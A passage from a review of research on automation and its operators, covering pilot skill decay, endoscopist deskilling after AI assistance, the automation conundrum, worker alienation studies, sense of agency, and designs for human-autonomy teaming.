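Skill decay is harder to study in a laboratory because it can take months or years. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots who already had years of exposure to automation and an average of nearly 18,000 flying hours. In a full flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, each pilot flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (the climb away from an abandoned landing) with different amounts of automation.

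The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills. Only two of the 16 said they at least sometimes practised with the autopilot and the flight director both off. Yet during the arrival they made 7 speed errors in 48 assignments with both off, compared with 4 in 48 when the autopilot flew and 11 with the flight director on and the autopilot off. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots did control speed less well in the busier missed approach, where they made 12 errors in 32 assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions and 2 in the other.

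The pilots were much worse at navigation. The researchers took away the flight management computer, which follows the planned route and sets up each new leg, and asked the pilots to navigate by radio beacons. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, but they had trouble keeping track of the flight. Four pilots failed to set the final approach course printed on their chart, seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and six then flew the wrong heading. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error. None of the pilots practised this kind of navigation at work.

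Casner and his team also introduced three instrument faults, after secretly disabling the warnings that would normally have alerted the pilots.

| Response, out of 16 pilots | Altimeter lagging | Heading indicator wrong | All airspeed readings wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| Cross-checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| Diagnosed the fault | 13 | 9 | 15 |
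| Strayed from altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Nearly all the pilots noticed a problem, but many still got into trouble. With the airspeed fault, 15 of the 16 followed the false reading until the control column began to shake, which warns of an approaching stall. Fourteen lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at least four such warnings before they solved the problem, and one had 13. Pilots who said they at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings during airline training did no better than the others.

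About every two minutes, the researchers also asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. With the autopilot on, the pilots were thinking about something else 20% of the time, compared with about 7% when they flew by hand without the flight director. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who "set it and forget it" lose skills they would keep by following the flight closely while the computer navigates.

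That explanation is plausible, but the study is too small to establish it. With 16 pilots, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about 0.09 to 0.83. The researchers also measured mind-wandering in the same simulator sessions as the errors, so a pilot who was distracted that day could have made more mistakes without having lost any skill over the years.

The study did not test the same pilots earlier or compare them with pilots who had flown without automation, so by itself it shows which skills were weak but not how much they had declined. Casner's team describes an older experiment that did measure decline. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to proficiency, stopped their flying for four months, and tested them again. The pilots kept most of their hand-eye skill but lost much of the ability to remember procedures, picture their position and recognise abnormal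 situations. Because the pattern is the same in both studies, decay is the most likely explanation for the airline pilots' weak navigation, though the airline pilots, unlike those in the experiment, were still flying regularly.

If that is right, hand flying alone will not keep a pilot ready to take over. A pilot can steer by hand for an hour while following the flight director and get almost no practice working out where the aircraft is or what comes next.

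### Endoscopists after AI

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) suggested that doctors' unaided performance could fall within months. A colonoscopy is an examination of the bowel with a camera, done mainly to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen, and the study looked at what happened afterwards to examinations done without it.

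The 19 endoscopists were very experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. After the AI system was introduced, it was on or off depending on the date. The researchers compared the three months before its introduction with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction. Their main measure was the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

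| Examinations | Number | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result was similar after adjusting for the patients' age and sex, and the rate fell at all four centres. But the number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

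The study is observational, and the centres' workload changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres see more patients from their waiting lists, and examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons the adjustment missed, or busier doctors may have spent less time looking. Budzyń and colleagues could not check the second possibility because they had no data on how long the doctors took to withdraw the endoscope, which is when they inspect the bowel. They also note that the centres with the highest initial rates had the largest falls, which could partly be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months tends to be followed by a more ordinary one.

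The AI-assisted rate is hard to interpret for the same reason. It was 25.3%, lower than the unaided rate before the AI was introduced, although the adjusted difference was not statistically significant. If the doctors had lost some skill, the AI may have made up for only about half of the loss. But both later rates would also be lower, even with no loss of skill, if the second group of patients had fewer adenomas.

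Trials of AI usually compare aided and unaided examinations by doctors who do both. Budzyń and colleagues point out that if using the AI makes those doctors worse without it, as in the first reading, the comparison exaggerates the benefit. In these centres the AI appears to add 2.9 points compared with unaided examinations from the same months, but shows no gain over the months before it arrived.

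Even if the fall in detection was real, it need not mean that the doctors had lost a skill. The researchers suggest that people who rely on AI may become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. That is closer to complacency than to forgetting, and a doctor might recover from it quickly. In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise detection less and give more attention to other parts of the examination, such as exposing the whole bowel wall. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. The detection study did not measure whether the doctors had improved at anything else.

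A longer study found that endoscopists did not get worse at detecting adenomas unaided after AI was introduced. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an October 2025 editorial in the journal *Endoscopy*, describes the study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and analysed more than 4,700 matched examinations. Endoscopists who already found adenomas in at least 25% of examinations got better at unaided detection, and those with lower rates stayed about the same.

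If ordinary disuse had caused the Polish decline, three years of exposure should have caused a larger decline than three months. Okumura's result therefore counts against a general and lasting loss. But the study was observational and covered a single centre, and the research team included developers of the AI system. Its doctors may also have used the system differently from the Polish doctors or worked without it more often.

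In a reply to van de Sande and colleagues' letter, members of the Polish team described their work as hypothesis-generating and called for trials to test whether the effect is real. A direct test would randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for several months, then have them all examine similar patients unaided. Most AI trials randomise patients instead, which cannot answer the question because every doctor is still exposed to the AI.

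### The automation conundrum

In 2017, Endsley combined these problems into what she called the automation conundrum, which the National Academies committee quotes. The more automation a system has, and the more reliable and robust that automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed. Engineers who make automation more reliable may therefore leave operators less able to handle the failures that remain.

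As automation becomes more reliable, operators get less practice at taking over. Suppose an operator works 1,500 hours a year with a system that needs a takeover every 50 hours. That operator will do 30 real takeovers a year. If engineers make the system 100 times more reliable, the same operator will do one about every three years and four months. The remaining cases may also be harder, because engineers will usually have fixed the common and well-understood failures first.

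Reliability also affects attention, since people have less reason to check a system that has worked for a long time. The evidence for this is indirect. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh mainly found that people monitored a system less well when its reliability was constant, whether high or low, than when it varied. This supports the idea that people come to trust a steady system, but it does not show that a more reliable system always gets less scrutiny than a less reliable one.

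The conundrum is about how well people cope after a failure. More reliable automation can still be safer overall, because a large enough fall in the number of failures can outweigh poorer recoveries. But a safety case cannot assume that the human backup will stay as good as it was when the automation was less reliable. A company that multiplies the machine's new, lower failure rate by the operator's old rate of failed takeovers will underestimate the risk.

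### Does more automation do more harm?

If detachment grew steadily with automation, designers could limit it by automating less. Onnasch and colleagues examined the relationship in a 2014 meta-analysis, which pooled earlier studies, and described a "lumberjack effect", named for the idea that a taller tree falls harder. As the National Academies committee quotes them, more automation improves the joint performance of person and machine "when all is well" but also increases dependence, which may worsen performance when something fails.

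The most automated design will do best in tests of routine work, but a less automated one may do better when the automation fails, so a study has to measure both. A company that runs only routine tests could choose the design whose operators are least able to take over after a failure.

The effects of automation depend on which part of the task the machine takes over, as well as on how much is automated. The committee drew the following expectations from the research.

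| What the machine does | Likely effect on the operator |
|---|---|
| Helps people see and understand events | Least likely to put them out of the loop |
| Recommends decisions | May help if people can easily understand the basis, but can bias their judgement |
| Carries out actions to the operator's specifications | Cuts some workload, but needs extra monitoring or leaves the operator out of the loop when it is unreliable |
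| Handles a whole function, from gathering data to acting | Most likely to put people out of the loop and leave them with the consequences of an error |

A weather display and an autopilot may both save a pilot effort, but with the display, the pilot still has to decide what the weather means for the flight. An autopilot that analyzes the weather, selects a new route and flies it would give the pilot no reason to think about any of those steps.

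Researchers have long hoped that an intermediate level of automation would keep operators involved. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) tested a range of levels in a dynamic control task, instead of giving each task entirely to the person or the machine. The committee concluded from the wider research that intermediate levels improve situation awareness compared with full automation, but generally not enough to overcome the out-of-the-loop problem. That weakens Sheridan's suggestion that some intermediate level is best, at least for keeping operators involved.

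According to the committee, Kaber and Endsley found in 2004 that the level of automation mainly affected situation awareness, while the share of time spent under automated control mainly affected workload and readiness to take risks. Moderate automation for a whole shift could therefore harm the operator in different ways than high automation for ten minutes, and a single scale would not capture the difference.

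Some critics reject the scales altogether, arguing that levels of automation have no scientific grounding, assume a fixed division of work, and treat people and machines as interchangeable. Kaber and Endsley replied in separate 2018 papers that levels can change from moment to moment and that they give researchers a systematic way to study how automation affects people. The National Academies committee sided with Kaber and Endsley, though its review relies heavily on Endsley's research. The two positions are partly compatible, because a scale can help an experimenter describe what changed between two conditions and still be a poor guide to designing a whole job.

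The trade-off is also in dispute. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) challenged it using realistic process-control studies, and Wickens and colleagues (2020) responded. Unlike participants in a typical experiment, operators in a real control room have years of training, written procedures, alarms, and colleagues who may notice what one person misses. If these defences work, a trade-off found in simple tasks could be small or absent in a plant.

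A realistic study counts against the trade-off, though, only if the automation fails during the test. If operators only face faults elsewhere in the plant while the automation keeps working, their success is weak evidence of how they would perform without it. The failure should also be unexpected, and each crew can be tested only once before it starts to expect failures.

Studies of professional crews also tend to be small, because crews and full-scale simulators are scarce. Suppose 8 of 10 crews recovered from a failure under low automation and 5 of 10 under high automation. That would be a serious loss in a real plant, but a gap at least that large would turn up by chance about a third of the time even if automation made no difference. A study of that size could easily miss a trade-off that matters. A laboratory experiment can recruit enough people to detect one, but its participants may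 fall out of the loop much more easily than a trained crew would.

Studies that predate this dispute also suggest that the effect of automation can depend on the setting. Bainbridge cites Ephrath and Young, who found that manual control was better when people had a single variable to manage, but that an autopilot was better in a complex cockpit simulator. She also cites Johannsen and Rouse, who studied pilots in abnormal situations. With the autopilot on, pilots reported planning less deeply when the problem was in the environment, presumably because the autopilot was handling it. They reported planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency, perhaps because they didn't have to fly by hand and had more time to think. An autopilot can therefore make pilots less prepared to take over if it fails, even though it helps them prepare for other failures.

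## Does automation estrange operators from their work?

A person can monitor a process competently without feeling in charge of it or caring about it. Experiments in which operators take over from automation rarely detect this estrangement, because they score what operators notice and do. Sociologists were measuring it in factories by the 1960s, and psychologists have since measured parts of it in the laboratory.

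### Five meanings of alienation

Marx traced alienation to workers' loss of control over what they made and how. Later writers used the word for so many complaints that the idea became hard to test. Seeman (1959), in *On The Meaning of Alienation*, separated five meanings and tried to make each one measurable. The definitions below follow Shepard's 1968 doctoral thesis, *Man-Machine Relationships, Attitudes Toward Work and Meanings in the Work Role*, which built on Seeman's scheme. The examples are hypothetical.

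| Meaning | Definition | What an operator might experience |
|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness | Expecting that one's own actions will not bring about the result one wants | Software sets the order and pace of the work |
| Meaninglessness | Expecting to be unable to predict what one's actions will lead to | Entries disappear into a system nobody has explained |
| Normlessness | Expecting that approved behaviour will not achieve one's goals | Honest reporting makes the targets impossible to meet |
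| Isolation | Placing little value on goals that the organisation values | The operator does not care whether the plant runs well |
| Self-estrangement | Doing the work only as a means to something else | The operator watches the panel purely for the salary |

Isolation here does not mean loneliness. Someone alone in a control room all night may care a great deal about the plant.

Seeman defines alienation by what people expect and value, so an observer cannot tell whether operators are alienated just by looking at the machine. The crew of Asiana flight 214 had lost control of their airspeed, but they probably would not have counted as powerless while they believed the autothrottle was holding it. Meaninglessness is closest to detachment because both involve trouble predicting the system, but detachment depends on what operators actually know, while meaninglessness depends on how well they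 think they can predict it.

A person can also experience one of the five forms of alienation without another. Shepard gives the extreme example of a Calvinist who believes his fate is already decided but still values his religion. An operator might similarly have little control over a machine but be proud to work with it.

### The assembly line and the refinery

Blauner (1964) and Shepard expected alienation to rise and then fall as industry developed. A craftsman makes much of a product and decides how to make it. An assembly-line worker repeats a small part of the job at the line's speed. In an automated plant, a worker who monitors the process is again responsible for a larger share of it, so some of the craftsman's control and sense of meaning should return.

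Shepard tested this with 305 workers: 117 maintenance craftsmen and 96 assemblers from the car industry, and 92 control-room monitors at an oil refinery. He built an index for each attitude and split it near the median, so "high" in the table means high compared with the other workers in the study.

| Share scoring high | Craftsmen | Assemblers | Refinery monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerlessness | 19% | 93% | 43% |
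| Meaninglessness | 42% | 73% | 34% |
| Normlessness | 52% | 63% | 36% |
| Isolation from the company's goals | 48% | 78% | 24% |
| Treating work as a means to other ends | 48% | 69% | 29% |
| Judging oneself by one's work | 52% | 43% | 61% |

The assemblers were the most alienated on every measure, as the curve predicts. The monitors did better than the craftsmen on everything except powerlessness, where they did much worse. So automation's effect on an operator's sense of control may depend on the job it replaces. Someone who moves from an assembly line to a control room will probably gain some control. An airline pilot who used to fly by hand started out more like the craftsman, and could lose some.

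The refinery was also an unusually good employer in ways that had little to do with its machines. Monitors had to take readings at set times and eat in the control room, but between readings they could talk, read or eat. The company ranked its operators from seven to one and usually filled each vacancy from the rank below, so senior operators had done the junior jobs. Shepard thought this promotion system, which the equipment did not require, helped them see how their work fitted together.

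The groups also differed in job security and age. Between 1958 and 1961, unemployment averaged 13.4% among car workers and 3.8% among workers in chemicals, which Shepard treats as similar to oil refining. About 90% of the assemblers were 35 or younger, compared with 15% of the craftsmen and a third of the monitors. When Shepard controlled for age or income, the differences in powerlessness and isolation remained, but several others lost statistical significance among older or better-paid workers. He interviewed the monitors at work and the car workers at home, which may have made the monitors more guarded about criticising their employer.

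Shepard regarded alienation as a withdrawal that results from powerlessness, meaninglessness and normlessness. Together with age, income and education, these conditions accounted for about 34% of the variation in isolation from the company's goals, but only 14% of the variation in how far people judged themselves by their work. His model therefore left most of the variation in both unexplained.

### Does control matter more than the machine?

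Marxist critics expected automation to strip work of skill and deepen alienation. A study by Hull, Friedman and Rogers appeared to contradict them, but Vallas and Yarrow (1987), in *Advanced Technology and Worker Alienation*, objected that it used job satisfaction to measure alienation in Marx's sense. A worker may be satisfied with a meaningless job because it pays well or because the last one was worse. This objection applies less to Shepard's indexes because he asked about control, purpose and goals.

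Vallas and Yarrow's other main objection, that technology has no fixed effect on workers, applies to him more directly. They argued that the effect depends on relations between workers and management and among the workers themselves. The refinery's promotion ladder is the sort of arrangement they had in mind.

Kohn (1976), in *Occupational structure and alienation*, used a sample survey of American men in civilian jobs to compare the two kinds of control in Marx's account of alienation. Control over the product, measured by ownership and position in the hierarchy, affected alienation only indirectly. Control over the work process, measured by how closely the men were supervised and how routine and complex their work was, had an appreciable direct effect on powerlessness, self-estrangement and normlessness.

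Automation can raise or lower each of these. Operators in one control room may solve hard problems without close supervision, while those in another follow a checklist and are timed. On Kohn's evidence, the second group should be more alienated, even if both groups use the same equipment and own shares in the company. But a survey cannot easily show whether the work caused the alienation, because people who already feel powerless may be more likely to end up in routine jobs.

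Kohn found that men in more bureaucratic organisations were less alienated. He took bureaucracy as a sign of greater division of labour, which Shepard's theory blames for alienation on the assembly line, so the finding appears to conflict with the curve. The two may be compatible, because an organisation can have many specialised departments and still give individuals varied work.

### What office computers did to clerks and professionals

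*Psychological and Organizational Implications of Computer-Mediated Work* (Zuboff, 1981) draws on field work in several large organisations and opens by describing four workers, including the bored and angry pilot. The other three, who worked in offices and at a newspaper, complained and also took action.

The second worker was a bill collector with over ten years' experience, who took pride in knowing his accounts and how to persuade people to pay. A new computer system distributed accounts at random and chose which one he worked on next. The work never stopped arriving, so he and other collectors recorded work they hadn't done. Their managers saw high productivity figures, but the monthly revenue didn't match them. In Seeman's terms, the collectors had become powerless and then normless.

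A bank's data analyst didn't trust a system whose calculations she couldn't see, so she repeated most of them by hand, and her reports took almost twice as long as they should have. At a newspaper, former linotype operators who now typed into terminals talked at night about how to make the system fail. Another bank gave its twenty credit analysts software for routine calculations. Six months later none had used it, because they thought it intruded on the part of the job that required thinking.

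Zuboff suggests that work also loses meaning when people can no longer see or touch what they work on. A regional bank auditor who used to visit branches and talk to staff now received the branches' figures on a screen. He found this quicker in some ways, but told her that he might be auditing but didn't feel like he was.

Management's choices did much to shape the collectors' system. Its designers had tried to capture the expertise of a manager with thirty years in collections. The manager also believed that people no longer wanted to work, and according to Zuboff, the designers built that attitude into the system too. At Volvo's Kalmar plant, workers protested when a computer flashed a red light to signal a quality problem. They wanted a foreman, someone they could argue with, to tell them instead, though they did not object to quality control itself.

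Zuboff's interviews show how estrangement can affect behaviour, but she doesn't say how many people felt estranged, and she has no comparison group that kept the old procedures. The collectors also faced a faster pace and closer monitoring, so their loss of judgement may not have been the main grievance. The false entries are stronger evidence than the complaints because they left a gap between reported work and money collected.

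### Measuring felt control in a flight task

The sense of agency is the feeling of controlling one's actions and their effects. Researchers can ask people about it directly, but the answers may reflect only what people know about who did what. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, therefore added an indirect measure based on time. People tend to perceive a deliberate action and its result as closer together in time than they are, an effect called intentional binding. Longer estimates of the same delay therefore suggest a weaker sense of agency.

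Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none with particular expertise in flying, supervised a simulated aircraft on a set route. Software warned them when another aircraft got in the way. Avoiding it meant choosing a new heading, entering it with a scroll wheel and pressing a button to engage it. At the lowest level of automation, the participant did all three. At the second level the software chose the heading, at the third it also entered it, and at the highest it did everything while the participant watched.

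After 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds, a message showed whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the length of the delay. They completed nine trials at each level and then rated, from 0 to 3, how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

The estimated delays got longer and the ratings fell with each step up in automation. The change in the estimates was clear at the two longer delays but not significant at the shortest. The falling ratings are unsurprising, because someone who only watched the manoeuvre was right to deny having caused it. The time estimates are more informative, particularly at the three levels where the participant pressed the button, because the final action was the same each time, yet the delay after it seemed longer when the software had already chosen or entered the heading. Participants apparently felt less like they were acting when they approved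 a machine's decision than when they carried out their own.

The fully automatic condition is harder to interpret because participants timed the delay from a light and a sound instead of their own button press, so the event that started the delay changed along with their level of control. The two measures had an average within-person correlation of −0.84, but each person contributed only four points, and any two measures that change steadily across four levels will correlate strongly.

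There is also some doubt about what the time estimates measure. *The Sense of Agency in Driving Automation*, a review, interprets the result as showing that automation weakens both people's perception of the causal link between an action and its effect and their sense of having caused the effect. Berberian and colleagues left it to later research to test whether people who felt more in control performed better.

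*What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* describes another experiment, in which people's sense of agency was stronger when they had more alternatives to choose from and weakest when they had only one. A system that recommends a single action and waits for approval keeps the operator formally in charge but may do little for their sense of control.

### Motivation after using generative AI

Suqing Wu, Yukun Liu and colleagues ran four studies of what happens when people go back to working without AI. More than 3,500 participants did common office tasks such as drafting emails, brainstorming and writing a performance review. Fortune (2025) reports that some used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while a comparison group did both without help.

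The researchers summarised their results in a Harvard Business Review article, reprinted as the American Association for Physician Leadership's *Research*. AI improved the work it was used for, making performance reviews, for example, longer, more analytical and more helpful in tone. But when participants moved on to a task without AI, their intrinsic motivation (interest in the work for its own sake) fell by an average of 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. The comparison group stayed roughly steady. If those percentages refer to rating scores, a motivation rating of 5 out of 7 would fall to about 4.5.

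The researchers attribute the fall in motivation partly to participants feeling less in control while using the AI, since control is an important source of motivation. But motivation fell when participants went back to working alone, which was also when their sense of control recovered. If loss of control were the whole explanation, motivation should have recovered too. The researchers also raise a simpler possibility, that writing an email unaided feels tedious by contrast just after a machine has done the hard part of another task.

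Contrast might wear off within an hour, so the experiments provide little evidence about people who use AI every day for years. The researchers warn of lower job satisfaction and even burnout, but they are extrapolating from short tasks. The studies do show that an employer who measures only the AI-assisted task could miss a negative effect that appears in the next one.

Other studies suggest that the effect depends largely on how people use the AI. *Writing with AI Lowers Psychological Ownership, but Longer Prompts Can Help* (2024) reports two experiments on whether people feel that a text is theirs. The proposed explanation for the benefit of longer prompts is that writers put more time, effort and thought into them, and so more of themselves into the result. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* finds that a passive role in the early creative stages can reduce satisfaction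 and quality, and that stronger writers may suffer more from being left out. This fits Kohn's finding about control over the process, though confirming a machine's draft is a much smaller thing than a career of closely supervised work.

Some evidence suggests the opposite. *Unlocking human potential in the AI Age* links working with AI to greater engagement, through more meaningful work and more confidence in one's creative ability. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* cites several studies in which AI raised motivation, including an eight-week course where Chinese language students felt more in control. These results and those of Wu's team could both be right, because students using a tool to improve at something differ from employees whose tool takes over the interesting part of their job, and Wu's team also measured motivation on a task where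 the AI was no longer available.

### Responsibility without control

An operator can still be held responsible for actions that automation has taken over. Under US aviation rules, the pilot in command, including one on the ground, is legally responsible for the outcome of a flight however much of it is automated. Aerospace America reports Pritchett's explanation that a pilot can delegate authority to the automation and take it back, but cannot delegate responsibility.

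Suppose an aircraft's software gives a remote pilot 10 seconds to veto a manoeuvre, but the pilot needs 20 seconds to work out whether it is safe. The pilot has to decide without knowing, and is responsible either way. The anthropologist Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who is blamed for a failure they could hardly have prevented.

The legal rule serves a reasonable purpose by making somebody answerable for every flight and giving pilots a reason to understand the automation and to refuse a flight they consider unsafe. Pilots also make decisions long before an emergency, including when to switch the automation on. The rule is harder to defend when the operator had no influence over the design or the training and too little time to act.

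Flight 214 is an intermediate case. The crew had time to add power or abandon the landing, so they were not helpless, but neither Boeing's documentation nor Asiana's training had adequately described the exception that surprised them.

Accident statistics leave out the problems that operators handle successfully, so they can make operators look less useful than they are. Pritchett says technical malfunctions occur on about 20% of normal commercial flights, and pilots usually deal with them quietly. SafeTeam Consortium's *Design principles for digital assistants and HF assessment methodology* (2023) notes that people attribute 60 to 90% of major accidents in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to human error, although the errors often stem from poor design and inadequate support.

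Operators may feel less responsible for an action than they legally are. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* argues that people who feel less agency over an action also feel less responsible for it. If so, automating more of a flight could make pilots feel less responsible without changing their legal responsibility. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* advises designers to take particular care over the operator's sense of agency in systems where a human supervisor is held responsible for failures.

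### Is estrangement a safety problem or a welfare problem?

Estrangement could make work less safe, because operators who no longer care about the result may check less carefully or leave errors for somebody else to find. Zuboff quotes an office worker who said people tended to let mistakes stand because correcting them involved so much red tape. The Polish endoscopists' lower detection rate could also reflect reduced motivation, as the researchers suggested, but they did not measure motivation.

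That is weak evidence about accidents. Zuboff's clearest cases concern bills and reports, and neither Berberian's team nor Wu's tested whether people who felt less control or motivation were worse at catching a machine's failure. Estrangement might sometimes help operators catch errors. The analyst who distrusted her bank's computer and repeated its calculations was slow and unhappy, but she was more likely to find an error than a colleague who trusted it completely. To find out, researchers would have to measure operators' attitudes and then see how the same operators handled an unexpected failure.

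The case that estrangement harms welfare is stronger, because a boring or pointless job is bad for the person doing it even if nothing goes wrong. Kohn's survey and Shepard's both link alienation to a lack of control at work, and Wu's experiments, which had a comparison group, show a short-term loss of motivation. But these studies don't establish that automation usually makes working life worse, and Shepard's refinery monitors were much less alienated than the assemblers.

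The harm may also stay largely within the job. Seeman (1967), in *On the Personal Consequences of Alienation in Work*, studied a random sample of working men in a Swedish community to see whether unrewarding work led to the wider problems that social critics blamed on it, such as hostility between groups, political withdrawal and a general sense of powerlessness. He found little evidence that it did.

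An airline concerned only with safety might give bored pilots more simulator training. That could keep them ready for a failure, but they would still spend most of their working hours watching a panel. To improve the job itself, the airline would have to give them more decisions to make during ordinary flights.

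## What makes people and machines a team, and how should that help?

Team designs would have operators plan and act together with the machine, which would give them more to decide during ordinary work. A human-autonomy team differs from supervisory control in that the person and the machine depend on each other, share a goal and influence each other. Many supervised machines already have some of these features, so the difference is partly one of degree.

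*Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes dependence from interdependence. A person or machine is dependent if it lacks something it needs to do an activity competently, such as knowledge, skill or battery power. Interdependence is the complementary relationships through which the parties manage such needs. A blind person who gets a guide dog gains help with finding the way, but now needs a means of controlling where the dog goes. Similarly, an autopilot steers for the pilot, who then needs to know which mode it is in.

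The same paper uses a train to show why the shared goal matters. A cargo car cannot move without the engine, and the engine cannot carry cargo without the car. They need each other only if the job is to deliver the cargo, because otherwise the engine could leave alone. For software, sharing a goal can mean little more than ranking outcomes roughly as the operator would. For example, if a flight has a stroke patient on board, a tool that recommends diversion airports does not share the crew's goal if it favours an airport's services over a quick arrival.

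Supervised machines most often lack two-way influence with the people who supervise them. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021) compare a pilot setting an autopilot's heading and altitude to someone choosing a floor in a lift. The autopilot does a predictable job that the pilot can easily check. A robotic wingman, an uncrewed aircraft that flies beside a crewed fighter, would have to choose many of its own actions, and the pilot would have to rely on it without checking each one.

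### What teamwork requires

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) draws four requirements for teamwork from how people coordinate. Participants must agree to work together, be able to predict each other's actions, be able to redirect each other, and maintain common ground, which is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share.

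They call the agreement a Basic Compact. It is often unspoken, and it commits people to relaxing their own short-term goals for the team's sake, correcting misunderstandings, and telling the others if they are dropping out. The autothrottle on Asiana flight 214 did this last part badly. When it stopped controlling the speed, the only notice was a word on a display. Pilots would expect a human colleague to say so and wait for an answer.

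Common ground also takes effort to maintain. During an Army exercise that Klein and his co-authors observed, an important event appeared on a shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had seen it, so he called to check. An interface could ask people to acknowledge such messages, but operators can press a button without taking the message in.

One of the ten challenges, getting automation to signal trouble before it fails, bears directly on brittleness. Designers usually rely on an alarm with a fixed threshold, but according to Klein and colleagues, such alarms tend to come too early or too late because they ignore the context. Suppose an autopilot is using 60% of its available correction. In gusty air that may be routine, but in smooth air, after a steady rise, it may mean ice is building up on a wing. An alarm set at 50% would sound too often in gusts,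 while one set at 90% might leave the pilots little time to respond. A better signal would also take account of the trend and the weather.

Another challenge is to limit the time and energy that coordination takes, including signalling, monitoring and explaining. For example, a machine that explained every action would be a poor teammate for a busy pilot.

Other researchers work with shorter lists. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, name two basic properties, observability and directability, and *Coactive Design* adds predictability. Johnson and Vera (2019), in *No AI Is an Island*, explain all three:

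- Observability means that others can see one's status and what one knows about the task, the team and the surroundings.
- Predictability means that others can foresee one's actions well enough to plan their own.
- Directability means that others can influence what one does.

Each is meant to work both ways, so the machine also needs information about the operator and a way to influence what the operator does.

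These requirements can be modest in practice. Johnson and Vera's example is a later model of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its app shows the owner which areas it has cleaned, how long a job will take and when it has finished, and lets the owner schedule cleaning. The original model bumped around the room at random, so it had no map to show. To make the robot more observable and predictable, its engineers had to change how it planned its route as well as what appeared on the screen.

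### Interdependence analysis on one small task

Designers need more than a general list of requirements to know what to build. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) offers a method, which is to split a single decision into steps and identify what each party needs from the other at each step. In the paper's example, a computer finds options, selects one, acts after a person approves, and reports what happened.

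| Step | What the operator needs from the computer | What the computer needs from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Find options | Whether it is available and working | A request, and information about the surroundings and the operator |
| Select one | The options, their ranking and the factors behind it | A request, and the operator's preferences |
| Act | The proposed action, the reasoning and the confidence level | Approval, and any constraints |
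| Report | The state of the action and the surroundings, and how well it is going | What to report, when, how and to whom |

Some of these needs are "hard", meaning the task cannot go ahead without them. If a computer is choosing where to divert an aircraft, for example, it cannot act without the operator's approval, and the operator cannot approve an airport without knowing which one the computer has chosen. The reasoning, the confidence level and the progress report are "soft", because the aircraft could divert without them.

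A designer who met only the hard needs would produce a screen with an airport's name and a button marked "approve". It would work, but the operator would have no basis for the decision. Showing the computer's reasoning and confidence level should reduce detachment, because the operator can follow how the computer reached its choice. Letting the operator enter preferences and constraints should reduce brittleness, because the operator may know something the computer doesn't, such as that a hospital near the airport has flooded.

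Both versions would be at level 5 on Sheridan's scale, because the computer acts after approval in both. This supports the 2011 paper's complaint that levels give designers too little guidance. The paper also argues that a machine's level depends on how narrowly we define the task. A driverless car that can follow an empty road but not handle traffic is semi-autonomous at driving and fully autonomous at following an empty road.

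The example keeps the steps in sequence to simplify the discussion, but the paper notes that in most teamwork they overlap. While the aircraft is turning towards the new airport, the operator may still be judging the choice and will need a way to stop or change it. Under the original scale, the person was to be informed in time to stop the action, but the list of functions did not include "stop".

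### The main designs

Designers have proposed several ways of meeting these needs, and many systems combine them.

| Design | What the machine does | What the operator does | How it should help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Shows what it is doing, why, and how sure it is | Judges whether to rely on it | Reduces detachment by making the process easier to follow |
| Negotiation | Offers options and recalculates them on request | Changes priorities, adds constraints and suggests options | Reduces brittleness by adding knowledge the machine lacks |
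| Plays | Carries out its part of a named plan | Chooses the plan, and with it who does what | Reduces detachment by making the machine's next actions predictable |
| Critiquing | Looks for problems in the operator's plan | Makes the plan and answers the criticism | Reduces detachment by keeping the planning with the operator |
| Adaptive automation | Changes the division of work as conditions change | Works with the current division | Keeps the operator involved when the load is low and helps when it is high |
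| Adaptable automation | Does the tasks assigned to it | Changes the division of work | Reduces detachment and estrangement by leaving the choice with the operator |

Most of these are meant to reduce detachment. Operators who gain a real choice should also feel less estranged, if Kohn was right that control over the work process matters more than ownership or rank.

#### Transparency

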